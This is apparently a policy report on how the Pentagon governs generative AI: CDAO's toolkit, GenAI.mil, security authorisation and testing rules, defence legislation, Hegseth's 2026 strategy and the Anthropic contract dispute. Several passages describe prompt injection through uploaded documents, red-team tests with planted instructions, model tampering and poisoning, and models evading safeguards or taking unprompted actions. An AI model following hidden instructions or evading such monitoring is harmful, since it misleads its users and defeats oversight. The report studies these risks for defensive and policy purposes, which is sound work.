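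Item 7.1.5 deals with unintended uses, which can arise without an attacker. After a few months, a clerk may ask the assistant which of two units should get the last spare gearbox. The answer isn't in the manuals, but the model will probably write something plausible. Good evidence would be a monthly review of, say, 200 questions by an officer with the authority to forbid a new use or have it tested. The sample will almost certainly include some unintended uses if they make up 3 percent of questions, but if they make up only 0.1 percent, there is about an 82 percent chance that it will include none. The brigade therefore also needs a simple way for users to report unintended uses by colleagues.

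### How good are the questions?

The topics are well chosen. A team that took item 4.1.4 seriously would consider most of the main attacks on a language model, and a reviewer could learn a lot from its answers. The weakness, as in the RAI Toolkit, is that CDAO mostly asks how a team will do something and sets no threshold for doing it well. For example, a team could answer the question on prompt injection either by writing that it filters inputs or by describing its permissions, its test with 300 planted instructions and the results.

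Teams may also choose which questions to use. CDAO is stricter about the web version of the earlier toolkit, advising even small teams to go thoroughly through every step. The military services can limit this choice. *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes commands responsible for ensuring that their people use appropriate risk frameworks. But it lists the RAI Toolkit as one option alongside NIST's framework and the Defense Innovation Unit's guidance, so a command can comply without using the toolkit.

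Many of the questions are hard to answer unless the team can find out how a model was made. Most military projects will buy or rent their models, and vendors treat their training data and internal test results as trade secrets, which a brigade has little power to change. CDAO could ask each vendor once on behalf of the whole department and share the answers, so that hundreds of projects don't each make the same request and get refused.

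The toolkit has only one testing question about agents, item 5.1.11. That was easier to defend in December 2024, when few organisations let language models act for them. Agents have since become the more dangerous use, and the question covers very little of it.

The glossary contains a small but plain error that a careful second edition would have removed. Under "quantization", which means storing a model's weights with less precision so that it runs on smaller hardware, CDAO printed the definition of prompt injection. An engineer will notice immediately, but a contracting officer who relies on the glossary may mistake quantization for a type of attack when a vendor offers a quantized model.

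There is a reasonable case for leaving thresholds out of the toolkit. Task Force Lima concluded that the capabilities and limitations of generative AI were changing rapidly, and that its security problems changed faster than the Pentagon's procedures for authorising networks. If CDAO had set a maximum success rate for prompt injection in 2024, it would probably have been either unachievable then or far too lenient for the models of 2026. The right threshold also depends on what the system is used for. But CDAO could have required each team to set its own thresholds before testing and have someone outside the project approve them. This would have kept the flexibility while making it harder for teams to choose a threshold after seeing the results.

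The argument for a flexible, living document also depends on someone updating it. At the launch, CDAO promised regular updates and planned to merge the contents into the web version of the RAI Toolkit soon. Two years later, version 1.0 still appears to be the latest edition. In February 2026, CDAO still described the RAI Toolkit on its web page as a minimum viable product (a first version with just enough in it to be useful) that it would continuously update. By contrast, the cybersecurity guide that accompanies the toolkits first appeared in July 2024, and its second version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), followed a year later.

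One possible reason is that CDAO recommended closing Task Force Lima, the group behind the work, in the same month the toolkit was released. It also recommended spreading the task force's duties among permanent offices. CDAO remained responsible for developing the guidelines and guardrails further, but it had many other responsibilities, and the following summer it stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary.

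### GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025, a year after the toolkit appeared, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial language models to almost all of the Pentagon's service members, civilian staff and contractors, about three million people. Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, reports that he told them to start using it immediately and to make AI part of their "battle rhythm every single day". The first step in CDAO's assessment is to decide whether a task needs generative AI, and an order to use it daily leaves staff little room to decide that it doesn't.

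Google's Gemini was the first model on the site. In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that OpenAI's ChatGPT would join (Breaking Defense, 2026), but staff had to wait until 31 August. xAI's Grok arrived with ChatGPT, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributed ChatGPT's approval for unclassified work to months of security testing, whereas the January 2026 strategy aims to deliver the newest models within 30 days of public release.

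*ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an official news article by Lopez, reports that the Pentagon has cleared its version of Gemini for Impact Level 5, a rating for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified military data. The rating allows staff to enter controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy restricts them from sharing freely. GenAI.mil therefore meets the need that Task Force Lima identified, since a clerk now has a permitted place to put a sensitive spreadsheet. The brigade in the example might not need to buy a model, because GenAI.mil can already answer questions from documents that users upload.

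Use has grown quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million people on the platform by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million at the end of August. In September, more than 2 million people used the platform in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

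These figures measure how widely people use the platform, but not how much they depend on it. In May, CDO Magazine (2026) reported 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts since the launch. That is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or roughly two a week for somebody who joined at the start. Michael described mostly administrative tasks, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. He also said that so few people had used AI before because the rules had been unclear, "so we just blew through that". He may have meant that a single official site ended the confusion, or that the Pentagon stopped worrying about the rules.

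Little has been published about the platform's safeguards. An Impact Level concerns how well a cloud service protects the data on it, and a service can meet the standard even if its model follows a hidden instruction in a file. Users had uploaded 6.9 million documents by May, and the platform can also draw on web pages, so outsiders have many ways to get text to the models. If one in 100,000 uploaded documents contained a hidden instruction, there would be about 69 such documents. Lopez's article gives no results for prompt injection or robustness, and neither it nor Arroyo's summary of the launch memo mentions the GenAI Toolkit.

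Training is better documented. Lopez reports that the department offers free live and on-demand courses for each model, but does not mention any requirement to take one before logging in. This is consistent with the 2024 memo, which only told staff to consider such a requirement. Morgan wrote in January 2026 that most units had no formal training in generative AI, but he was promoting a course and the platform was only a month old, so his remark is weak evidence of how much training units have now.

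The toolkit suits agents least well. Users had built more than 100,000 of them on the platform by April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Many may be little more than saved instructions attached to a few files. CDAO designed its assessment for projects with a manager, developers, testers and lawyers, but one person can make an agent like that in an afternoon. Each stage of the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets took two to six hours. At that rate, completing a single stage for each of 100,000 agents would take 100 to 300 people a year of full-time work. Nobody will do that, and an agent that tidies meeting notes doesn't warrant it. But the Pentagon needs a quick way to identify the few agents that can send messages, change records or read text from outsiders, and one question about testing does not provide it.

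## Which security and testing rules must a military AI system pass?

A military AI system needs an official's authorisation before it can run on a military network, and some systems must also pass operational tests or a weapons review. How firmly a rule binds depends on who wrote it. Congress writes statutes, which nobody in the Pentagon can waive unless the text allows it. The department writes directives and instructions, which bind its staff until the Secretary changes them. Named officials can grant exceptions to these, and the Barrier Removal Board, created under the January 2026 strategy, can waive requirements that no statute imposes. Guidance, such as the two responsible-AI toolkits and the civilian security guidelines, binds a project only if an order or a contract requires the project to follow it.

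Most statutory law on AI security does not yet apply directly to projects. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for AI, and until those rules exist, AI systems mainly go through procedures designed for ordinary software.

### The authority to operate

Instruction 8510.01 requires every Pentagon system to have a valid authorisation before it begins operating. The instruction helps carry out a federal law that makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information systems. For the brigade's hypothetical logistics assistant, the process would run as follows:

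1. **Categorise the system.** The team estimates how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause, and rates each as low, moderate or high. The brigade might rate confidentiality as moderate because some manuals contain controlled information, and integrity as moderate because a false torque setting could cost a truck its wheel. Availability could be low, since mechanics can still open the manuals themselves.
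2. **Choose and apply controls.** Each set of ratings has a matching list of controls, drawn from NIST's catalogue. The team can adapt the list if it records every deviation in a security plan. It also inherits some controls, such as locked server rooms, from the cloud service that hosts the assistant.
3. **Assess the controls.** An assessor checks that they work, for instance by trying to open the assistant's logs from a mechanic's account. The team enters any weakness it cannot fix at once in a plan of action.
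4. **Authorise.** An authorising official reads the evidence and approves the system, approves it with conditions, or refuses. An official who approves the system formally accepts the remaining risk.
5. **Monitor.** The team scans for new flaws, installs patches and reviews the controls at least once a year.

Every system needs authorisation from an official, who formally accepts its risk and has wide discretion over how much risk to accept. The official can approve a system with serious unfixed flaws by justifying the decision in the plan of action. A team that has skipped steps can still receive a limited authorisation with conditions.

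Congress and the Pentagon have tried to speed up authorisation. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a new duty to set mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud services. The Department of War has announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct that relies on automation, continuous monitoring and the reuse of earlier assessments. The Department of Defense's *Pathway to AI Readiness* refers AI projects to Instruction 8510.01 and to the criteria for continuous authorisation, which lets a team with strong monitoring and active defences release changes without a new approval each time.

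### What happens when a vendor updates the model?

Assessment works best when a system stays close to the version the assessor examined. Developers who update ordinary software can list the changed lines and test the functions that depend on them, but a vendor that retrains a language model has no comparable list to show which functions to retest.

Suppose the brigade's testers planted 300 hidden instructions before approval and none of them worked. The vendor then releases a new version of the model that is better at following complicated requests, and nine of the same 300 now succeed. The attack success rate has risen from zero to 3 percent, but a vulnerability scanner finds nothing new because it looks for catalogued flaws in software, and the software has not changed. If the brigade rents the model over the internet, it may not know that the vendor has replaced it. A vendor that updates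 monthly will replace the model about twelve times between annual reviews.

The brigade can cause a similar change without the vendor by adding a supplier's new manual. The manual changes what the assistant tells mechanics, but an inspector who compares the program with its approved version will find no difference.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) addressed part of this problem. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Such a clause would give the brigade time to repeat its 300 tests. But the memorandum also calls for the most advanced models "without delay", and the approval step protects the brigade only if someone has the time and authority to reject a change.

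### The AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide

The Pentagon's chief information officer published version 2 of the Tailoring Guide on 14 July 2025 to adapt the ordinary process to AI. The guide does this mainly by dividing an AI system into a model and an infrastructure layer, which consists of the servers, network and software around the model. The infrastructure layer needs an authority to operate. The model instead goes through a lighter procedure called "Assess Only", in which the team collects evidence about the model and adds it to the infrastructure's file.

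That evidence should include where the model came from, how it was trained, the results of scans and security tests, and a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. The guide also has tables that match known attacks on AI with the controls most likely to help, using ATLAS, a public catalogue of such attacks from the research organisation MITRE. A team worried about tampering, for example, would find controls for checking a model's integrity, reviewing code and vetting suppliers.

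Several pieces of the advice concern problems that ordinary software rarely has:

- The team should decide in advance what would trigger retraining, and at what point the model stops learning. A model that keeps learning in service gives an enemy more chances to poison it.
- Monitoring should look for floods of junk data intended to influence the outputs, and for queries designed to make the monitoring itself expensive.
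- An AI system that connects to other systems needs a written agreement about what it will do there, partly so that network defenders don't mistake its activity for an intruder's.
- Disposal has to cover the weights, the data and the test results as well as the hardware.

The guide has little legal force of its own. The Department of Defense calls its content "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets each component choose how to meet the underlying requirements. The word "must" appears often, but usually with a reference to the instruction or law that creates the obligation. A component could ignore the tables of attacks without breaking a rule, but it would still need an authorisation to run the assistant. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems in operation, though components should use it when upgrading those systems and at annual reviews.

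The guide says that adding a model to an approved system, including through a vendor update, will typically not require a new authorisation. The team must check that the model brings no unacceptable risk, and the authorising official decides whether one is needed. This flexibility is sensible for small changes, since a full reauthorisation every month would stop most projects, but an official could also approve a very different model after a thin assessment. The guide acknowledges that there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough.

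Two other passages limit what a commander can conclude from an authorisation. Authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. They may also accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system if they justify this in writing and obtain an exception to policy. This might be reasonable for a small model on an isolated training computer, but if a model reads messages from outsiders, not monitoring it would remove one of the few ways to notice a successful attack.

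### What Congress ordered in the 2026 authorisation act

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year to set defence policy and authorise spending. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025 and contains the most detailed statutory requirements for AI security that the Pentagon has faced.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, model tampering, model extraction, data leakage, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", in which a model file runs hidden commands when loaded. It must also set training requirements for staff and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. In effect, Congress told the Pentagon to turn much of what the Tailoring Guide recommends into policy.

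The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires and to write it into the department's procurement rules. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft. It would protect model weights, source code and training data, and apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts the technology under a Pentagon contract. For the most capable AI systems, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computer systems. But the Secretary must weigh the security benefits against how much the requirements would slow AI development, which gives a reluctant department a statutory reason to ask for less.

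The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) governs how the models themselves are assessed. It requires a team under the head of CDAO to write a standard assessment framework covering performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon must then assess every "major" AI system against that framework.

| Duty | Section | Deadline |
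|---|---|---|
| Set up the model assessment team | 1533 | 1 June 2026 |
| Develop and implement the AI cybersecurity policy | 1512 | 16 June 2026 |
| Update Congress on the contractor framework | 1513 | 16 June 2026 |
| Report to Congress on current AI security practice and its gaps | 1512 | 31 August 2026 |
| Name lead organisations for different uses of AI | 1533 | 1 January 2027 |
| Finish the assessment framework | 1533 | 1 June 2027 |
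| Assess all major AI systems | 1533 | 1 January 2028 |

By early December 2026, almost six months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not published any policy under section 1512. It may have finished one without releasing it, and the reports and briefings go to congressional committees, so outsiders cannot easily tell which deadlines it has met. Congress set no automatic penalty for missing a deadline.

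Congress wanted the Pentagon to base its AI framework for contractors, as far as feasible, on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a programme that checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive information. In July 2026, the department kept the programme's self-assessments but dropped its plan to require certification by outside assessors, as Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*. If the AI framework follows that model, AI companies may be left to assess their own security.

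Progress on related subjects has been more visible. Another section of the act requires cybersecurity training to include AI content, and *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that the department was making AI a basic part of that training. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect in September and covers the use of AI to write software. Neither the training nor the guidance replaces a policy on attacks against the AI systems themselves.

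The definition of a "major" system could exclude some of the systems that most need assessment. A system counts only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military operations or department business, and compromising it would have serious consequences. GenAI.mil, with its millions of users, almost certainly qualifies. A headquarters assistant that can request drone flights might have only forty users and so not be assessed, although a successful attack on it could get people killed. Lawfare raised a separate concern that the Pentagon may pay less attention to safety in its assessments than the law's wording suggests.

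The act also bans the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek, certain other companies, and certain countries, including China and Russia. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case, for purposes such as research or counterterrorism. The policy, the contractor framework and the assessments have no comparable waiver.

### What lawmakers propose for fiscal 2027

The House passed its version of the next defence authorisation act by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). A new House text dated 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), combines the defence provisions with the intelligence and State Department authorisations. It was still an unnumbered bill.

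The AI proposals include three sections in a subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee. These would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, establish a framework for deploying new models rapidly, and update the policy on autonomy. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the reporting programme would also protect people who disclose problems. This would address a gap, because a unit whose AI assistant has followed a hidden instruction has no standard way to warn other units that use the same model. However, lawmakers often rewrite or drop sections of a subcommittee draft before a final vote.

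*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate bill, introduced by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, that would apply to contractors with AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights, and whether their models have evaded safeguards or taken unprompted actions. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

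The bill would give the Pentagon some of the information that a brigade cannot get from a vendor. That information would help an authorising official only if the Pentagon passed it on, and a small company that supplied the brigade directly would fall below the bill's threshold.

### Test and evaluation

An authorisation covers security risk, while test and evaluation, under Instruction 5000.89 and related manuals, checks whether the system does its job. In developmental testing, engineers check a system against its specifications, often in a laboratory. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions. The drone algorithm might find 95 percent of vehicles in stored footage and still fail an operational test because its alerts arrive too late for the analysts to act on.

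A US statute bars a major weapons programme from entering full production before it has completed initial operational testing. Much military AI falls outside that law because the forces buy it as a service or add it to equipment they already own. Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, applies operational testing to AI-enabled and autonomous systems in programmes that the Pentagon's operational test office oversees. A guidebook on developmental testing of AI followed in February 2025, but it is advisory.

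The Tailoring Guide connects this testing with the security process. Teams are to retest a model after administrators repair the infrastructure around it, because a repair can harm the model's performance. For example, if an administrator replaces insecure video software with a program that compresses the pictures more heavily, the network is safer, but the drone algorithm may miss small vehicles. The guide also calls for tests in a realistic operational environment, with an opponent trying to interfere.

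The rules set no general pass mark for such adversarial tests. If a red team hides 200 vehicles under netting and the algorithm finds 150, the algorithm's detection rate against that disguise is 75 percent. The project then decides whether that is good enough, as it does under the toolkits. A standard test method would at least let a commander compare two algorithms. Without one, a contractor can report 90 percent against loosely draped netting while a competitor reports 75 percent against netting that a skilled crew has arranged.

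NSPM-11 gave the NSA's director, acting for the Secretary, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard test methods for national security AI to White House officials for review. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is broader than the Pentagon's ethical principle of reliability, which calls for testing within a system's defined uses. Under the memorandum's definition, testers would try the desert-trained vehicle classifier in a city even if no one had approved it for use there, so commanders would know in advance how badly it failed.

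#### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to check the services' own testing and report the results to the Secretary and to lawmakers. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous strength. He argued that the office did work the law did not require and duplicated testing elsewhere in the department.

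The cut reduces the number of independent specialists who can read a test plan and object that the red team was too lenient. It does not remove testing from any programme, because the services still run most tests. AI makes the specialists' work harder, since a reviewer has to understand the training data as well as the weapon, and may have to repeat the review after each new version of the model.

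Congress partly protected this work in the fiscal 2026 act. The Secretary must give Congress a specified certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams and assessment groups that support operational testing. This requirement does not restore the office's staff.

### The extra review for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the policy for such weapons without banning them. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt.

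Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary responsible for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary responsible for acquisition joins them for the second. They consider whether the weapon will work as intended, how operators can stop it, and whether its security is adequate. Some weapons are exempt, including certain operator-supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles.

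The directive is stricter about learned models than the Tailoring Guide. If machine learning changes how a fielded weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again to show that it has kept its safety features. An authorising official could approve a new language model for the logistics assistant after a short assessment, but a new target-recognition model in an autonomous weapon requires fresh tests.

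The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review that every weapon requires. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and objected that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the fiscal 2026 act requires the department to report waivers to Congress.

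NSPM-11 gave the Secretary until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. In late July Just Security described the update as pending, and no new version had become public by early December. The January 2023 text, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists as the latest, therefore appears to remain in force.

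Much of the argument about the revision is over what counts as a weapon. The hypothetical drone algorithm probably falls outside the senior review, because it only flags vehicles for analysts. But if the army links it to one program that ranks the vehicles as targets and another that assigns a missile to each, an officer who has ten seconds to approve each strike may in practice be following the software. CSIS would treat the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security favours tighter definitions without an overhaul. The CSIS proposal better fits how armies now assemble software, because a review that examines only the missile will miss an error that began in the video. But the proposal would also send many more programs to a small group of very senior reviewers, who might then have to approve them with little scrutiny.

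### The intelligence agencies' assurance standard

The 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publish a standard on AI assurance. As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have published one, though a classified standard could exist. The recommendation had no deadline.

Other orders now address many of the same issues. The fiscal 2026 act requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs. Tech Policy Press notes that the criteria include fairness, transparency and lawfulness as well as efficacy, and that the agencies must develop testing standards for widely available commercial models. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence director until 3 October to write a joint strategy on AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices for all national security agencies. If that strategy becomes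 public, it could take the place of the missing standard and apply to the Pentagon too.

The same memorandum rescinded its October 2024 predecessor and the associated guidance, and gave officials 90 days to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. A project that had based its plans on the old guidance lost it in June, at least three months before all the new rules were due.

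### The rules compared

| Instrument | Legal force | Scope | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing law | Statute | Major weapons programmes, before full production | Nobody in the Pentagon |
| NDAA section 1512 | Statute, which obliges the Secretary to issue a policy | AI systems and models in national defence | Nobody in the Pentagon |
| NDAA section 1513 | Statute, which reaches contractors through procurement rules | AI that the Pentagon acquires | Nobody in the Pentagon, but the Secretary must weigh costs |
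| NDAA section 1532 | Statute | AI from DeepSeek and other banned sources | The Secretary, case by case |
| NDAA section 1533 | Statute | Major AI systems with at least 500 users | Nobody in the Pentagon |
| NSPM-11 | Presidential order to agencies | AI in national security agencies | The President; agency heads for some contract terminations |
| Instruction 8510.01 | Binding department policy | Every Pentagon system | Authorising officials may accept particular risks, but a system still needs authorisation |
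| Instruction 5000.89 and Manual 5000.101 | Binding department policy | Acquisition programmes; the manual covers AI under the test office's oversight | The department, except where a statute requires the test |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding department policy | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | The deputy secretary may waive the senior review in urgent need, but not the legal review |
| Tailoring Guide | Guidance | AI systems that the Pentagon or its contractors operate | No waiver needed |
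| RAI Toolkit and GenAI Toolkit | Voluntary | AI projects | No waiver needed |
| Intelligence assurance standard | None; apparently unpublished | AI in the intelligence agencies | Not applicable |

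## How did the 2026 AI strategy change who sets limits on military AI?

On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum that changed who can slow down or refuse a military use of AI. Until then, most limits came from Pentagon officials who test and authorise systems or from companies whose usage policies forbid certain uses of their models. Hegseth created a board that can waive many of the officials' requirements, and told the department's buyers to stop accepting usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. Seven weeks later the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over such a policy, and the two are still in court.

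### The memo of 9 January

In his memo setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), Hegseth treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI system is aligned when it does what the people responsible for it intend, so he is telling the department to tolerate some misbehaviour in exchange for speed.

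Whether that trade-off is a good one depends on the system. Hegseth launched seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including GenAI.mil and Agent Network, which develops agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. A poorly aligned agent might waste staff time in one project and help to kill the wrong people in another, but Hegseth ranked the risks the same way for both.

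Hegseth ordered CDAO to arrange with vendors that the forces can have the newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". The order requires only that such deployment be possible, so an official may still turn a model down. That official will probably have to explain the delay, though, because CDAO must report monthly on how fast the projects deploy. CDAO must also measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and which systems keep their funding will largely depend on these figures. None of the measures Hegseth named specifically counts errors or security incidents.

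The Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not imposed by statute. Hegseth told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, to set it up. CDAO also reports to Michael, so the official responsible for rapid adoption also oversees the board that can waive rules that slow it. Hegseth did not reserve a seat for testers or require the board to publish its waivers.

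In the memo, Hegseth says he wants to eliminate "blockers" to a list that includes authorisations to operate, as well as test and evaluation. "Blockers" could mean whatever delays a test, such as a shortage of ranges or staff, or it could mean the test itself. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts at least some testing and authorisation rules as obstacles.

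The passage on responsible AI, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", requires the models the department uses to be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers and of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Both conditions apply to suppliers. The ethical principles of 2020 mostly place duties on the Pentagon's own staff, and Hegseth's passage mentions none of these duties.

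### What stayed in force?

The board cannot override statutes or the law of war, so the forces must still follow the law of war, the operational testing law and the AI security duties in the fiscal 2026 defence act. The ethical principles also remain in effect because Hegseth did not withdraw them, and GAO still used them to describe responsible AI in October 2026. But they rest on a secretary's memorandum, so another memorandum could end them.

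Department directives and instructions are easier to waive because they are not statutes. On the memo's wording alone, the board could waive the senior review of autonomous weapons, although Directive 3000.09 reserves that waiver for the deputy secretary and allows it only in urgent need. A lawyer could argue that the directive's specific rule prevails over the memo's general one. The board could also reduce the evidence that an authorising official has to see without abolishing the authorisation. Such small waivers may matter more than dramatic ones, because nobody outside the project would notice them.

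Hegseth also gave three orders to carry out his version of responsible AI. One gave CDAO 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity". It is unclear whether CDAO finished them. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported in October that the Pentagon's contracting policy office had sent acquisition leaders a memo supporting President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The memo gives buyers instructions, and a benchmark would give them a test to run as well. A good benchmark would be hard to write, since testers can score a model on the range of a missile but will disagree about the objective answer to a political question. However, it might catch the crudest form of tampering, a general political slant.

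The second order gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It is unclear whether a standard text appeared by then, but the Pentagon was demanding that language in negotiations before Hegseth signed the memo.

The third order, for CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo, has no deadline. The GenAI Toolkit still appears to be in its first version, from 2024, so at least that part of the guidance has probably not changed. Until CDAO rewrites it, project teams have both a toolkit that recommends deciding whether AI suits the task and a strategy that cuts funding for systems with low use.

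### Can the Pentagon field a new model in 30 days?

The 30-day target is realistic for some systems. Suppose the vendor of the brigade's logistics assistant releases a new model, and the servers and software around it already have an authority to operate. The cloud host takes four days to install the model and verify the file. Security staff spend five days collecting evidence for the lighter "Assess Only" procedure, and a red team attacks the assistant for a week. Subject experts then take five days to grade its answers, and the authorising official takes three days to decide. These steps take 24 days, leaving six to introduce the model and rehearse switching back to the old one.

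The schedule works only if nothing goes wrong. If the red team finds a serious weakness on day 16, the vendor has to fix it and the team has to repeat at least some of the tests. The schedule also leaves out the month-long trial at one depot, which would take all 30 days.

Grading limits how much a team can learn in the time available. If 3,000 test questions produce no harmful answer, the true rate is probably below about one in 1,000. At five minutes per answer, grading them takes 250 hours, or a little over a week for five experts. But a model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 questions would still have about a 74 percent chance of producing none in the test. If two million people each asked it two questions a week, they would receive about 400 harmful answers a week.

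A vendor's first model takes much longer to deploy than an update. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil's users more than six months after the Pentagon's announcement in February 2026. Anthropic took 18 months to get security clearance for top-secret work, although a company needs this only once. Weapons are even further from meeting the target, because Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when a model changes, and those tests need troops, equipment and a range.

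The Pentagon could gain time without skipping steps by testing models before their public release. A vendor that gave the Pentagon access a month early would double the time available, and nothing in the memo rules this out. CDAO could also run the tests that all projects need once, and leave each project to test only its own use.

#### The arguments about speed

Security is the best argument for approving new models quickly. A known weakness in a language model usually remains until a new model replaces the old one. In Gray Swan's broader test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded nearly three times as often as attacks on its successor. A headquarters that took six months to approve the successor would have spent those months using a model that was much more vulnerable to these attacks.

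Reviewers also have an incentive to be slow. If they approve a system that fails, people blame them, but nobody traces a lost convoy to a route planner that was still awaiting approval. If a rival's staff can plan an operation in an hour and an American staff needs a day, the delay kills people just as surely as a software error does. Hegseth's order to weigh these risks "as if we were at war" is a crude correction for a real bias toward delay.

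However, a newer model that is better on average is not better at every task. Its weaknesses are also unfamiliar. Users have had time to learn when to distrust the old model, but rapid replacement may never give them that time with a new one. A model that goes to two million people in its first month can also spread an undetected flaw through the whole department at once. Finally, militaries compete on working systems, and the model is only one part of such a system. Fielding a model a month sooner gains little if the manuals are out of date or the troops have not trained with it.

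A single deadline for all models therefore makes little sense. Thirty days is reasonable for an assistant that can only write text, if people check the text and the team can restore the old model. For a model that sends orders or proposes targets, the deadline should depend on how long its tests take.

### What did Anthropic's policy exclude?

Most of what is public about the negotiations comes from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July, CDAO awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

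Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael by email that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law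 was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

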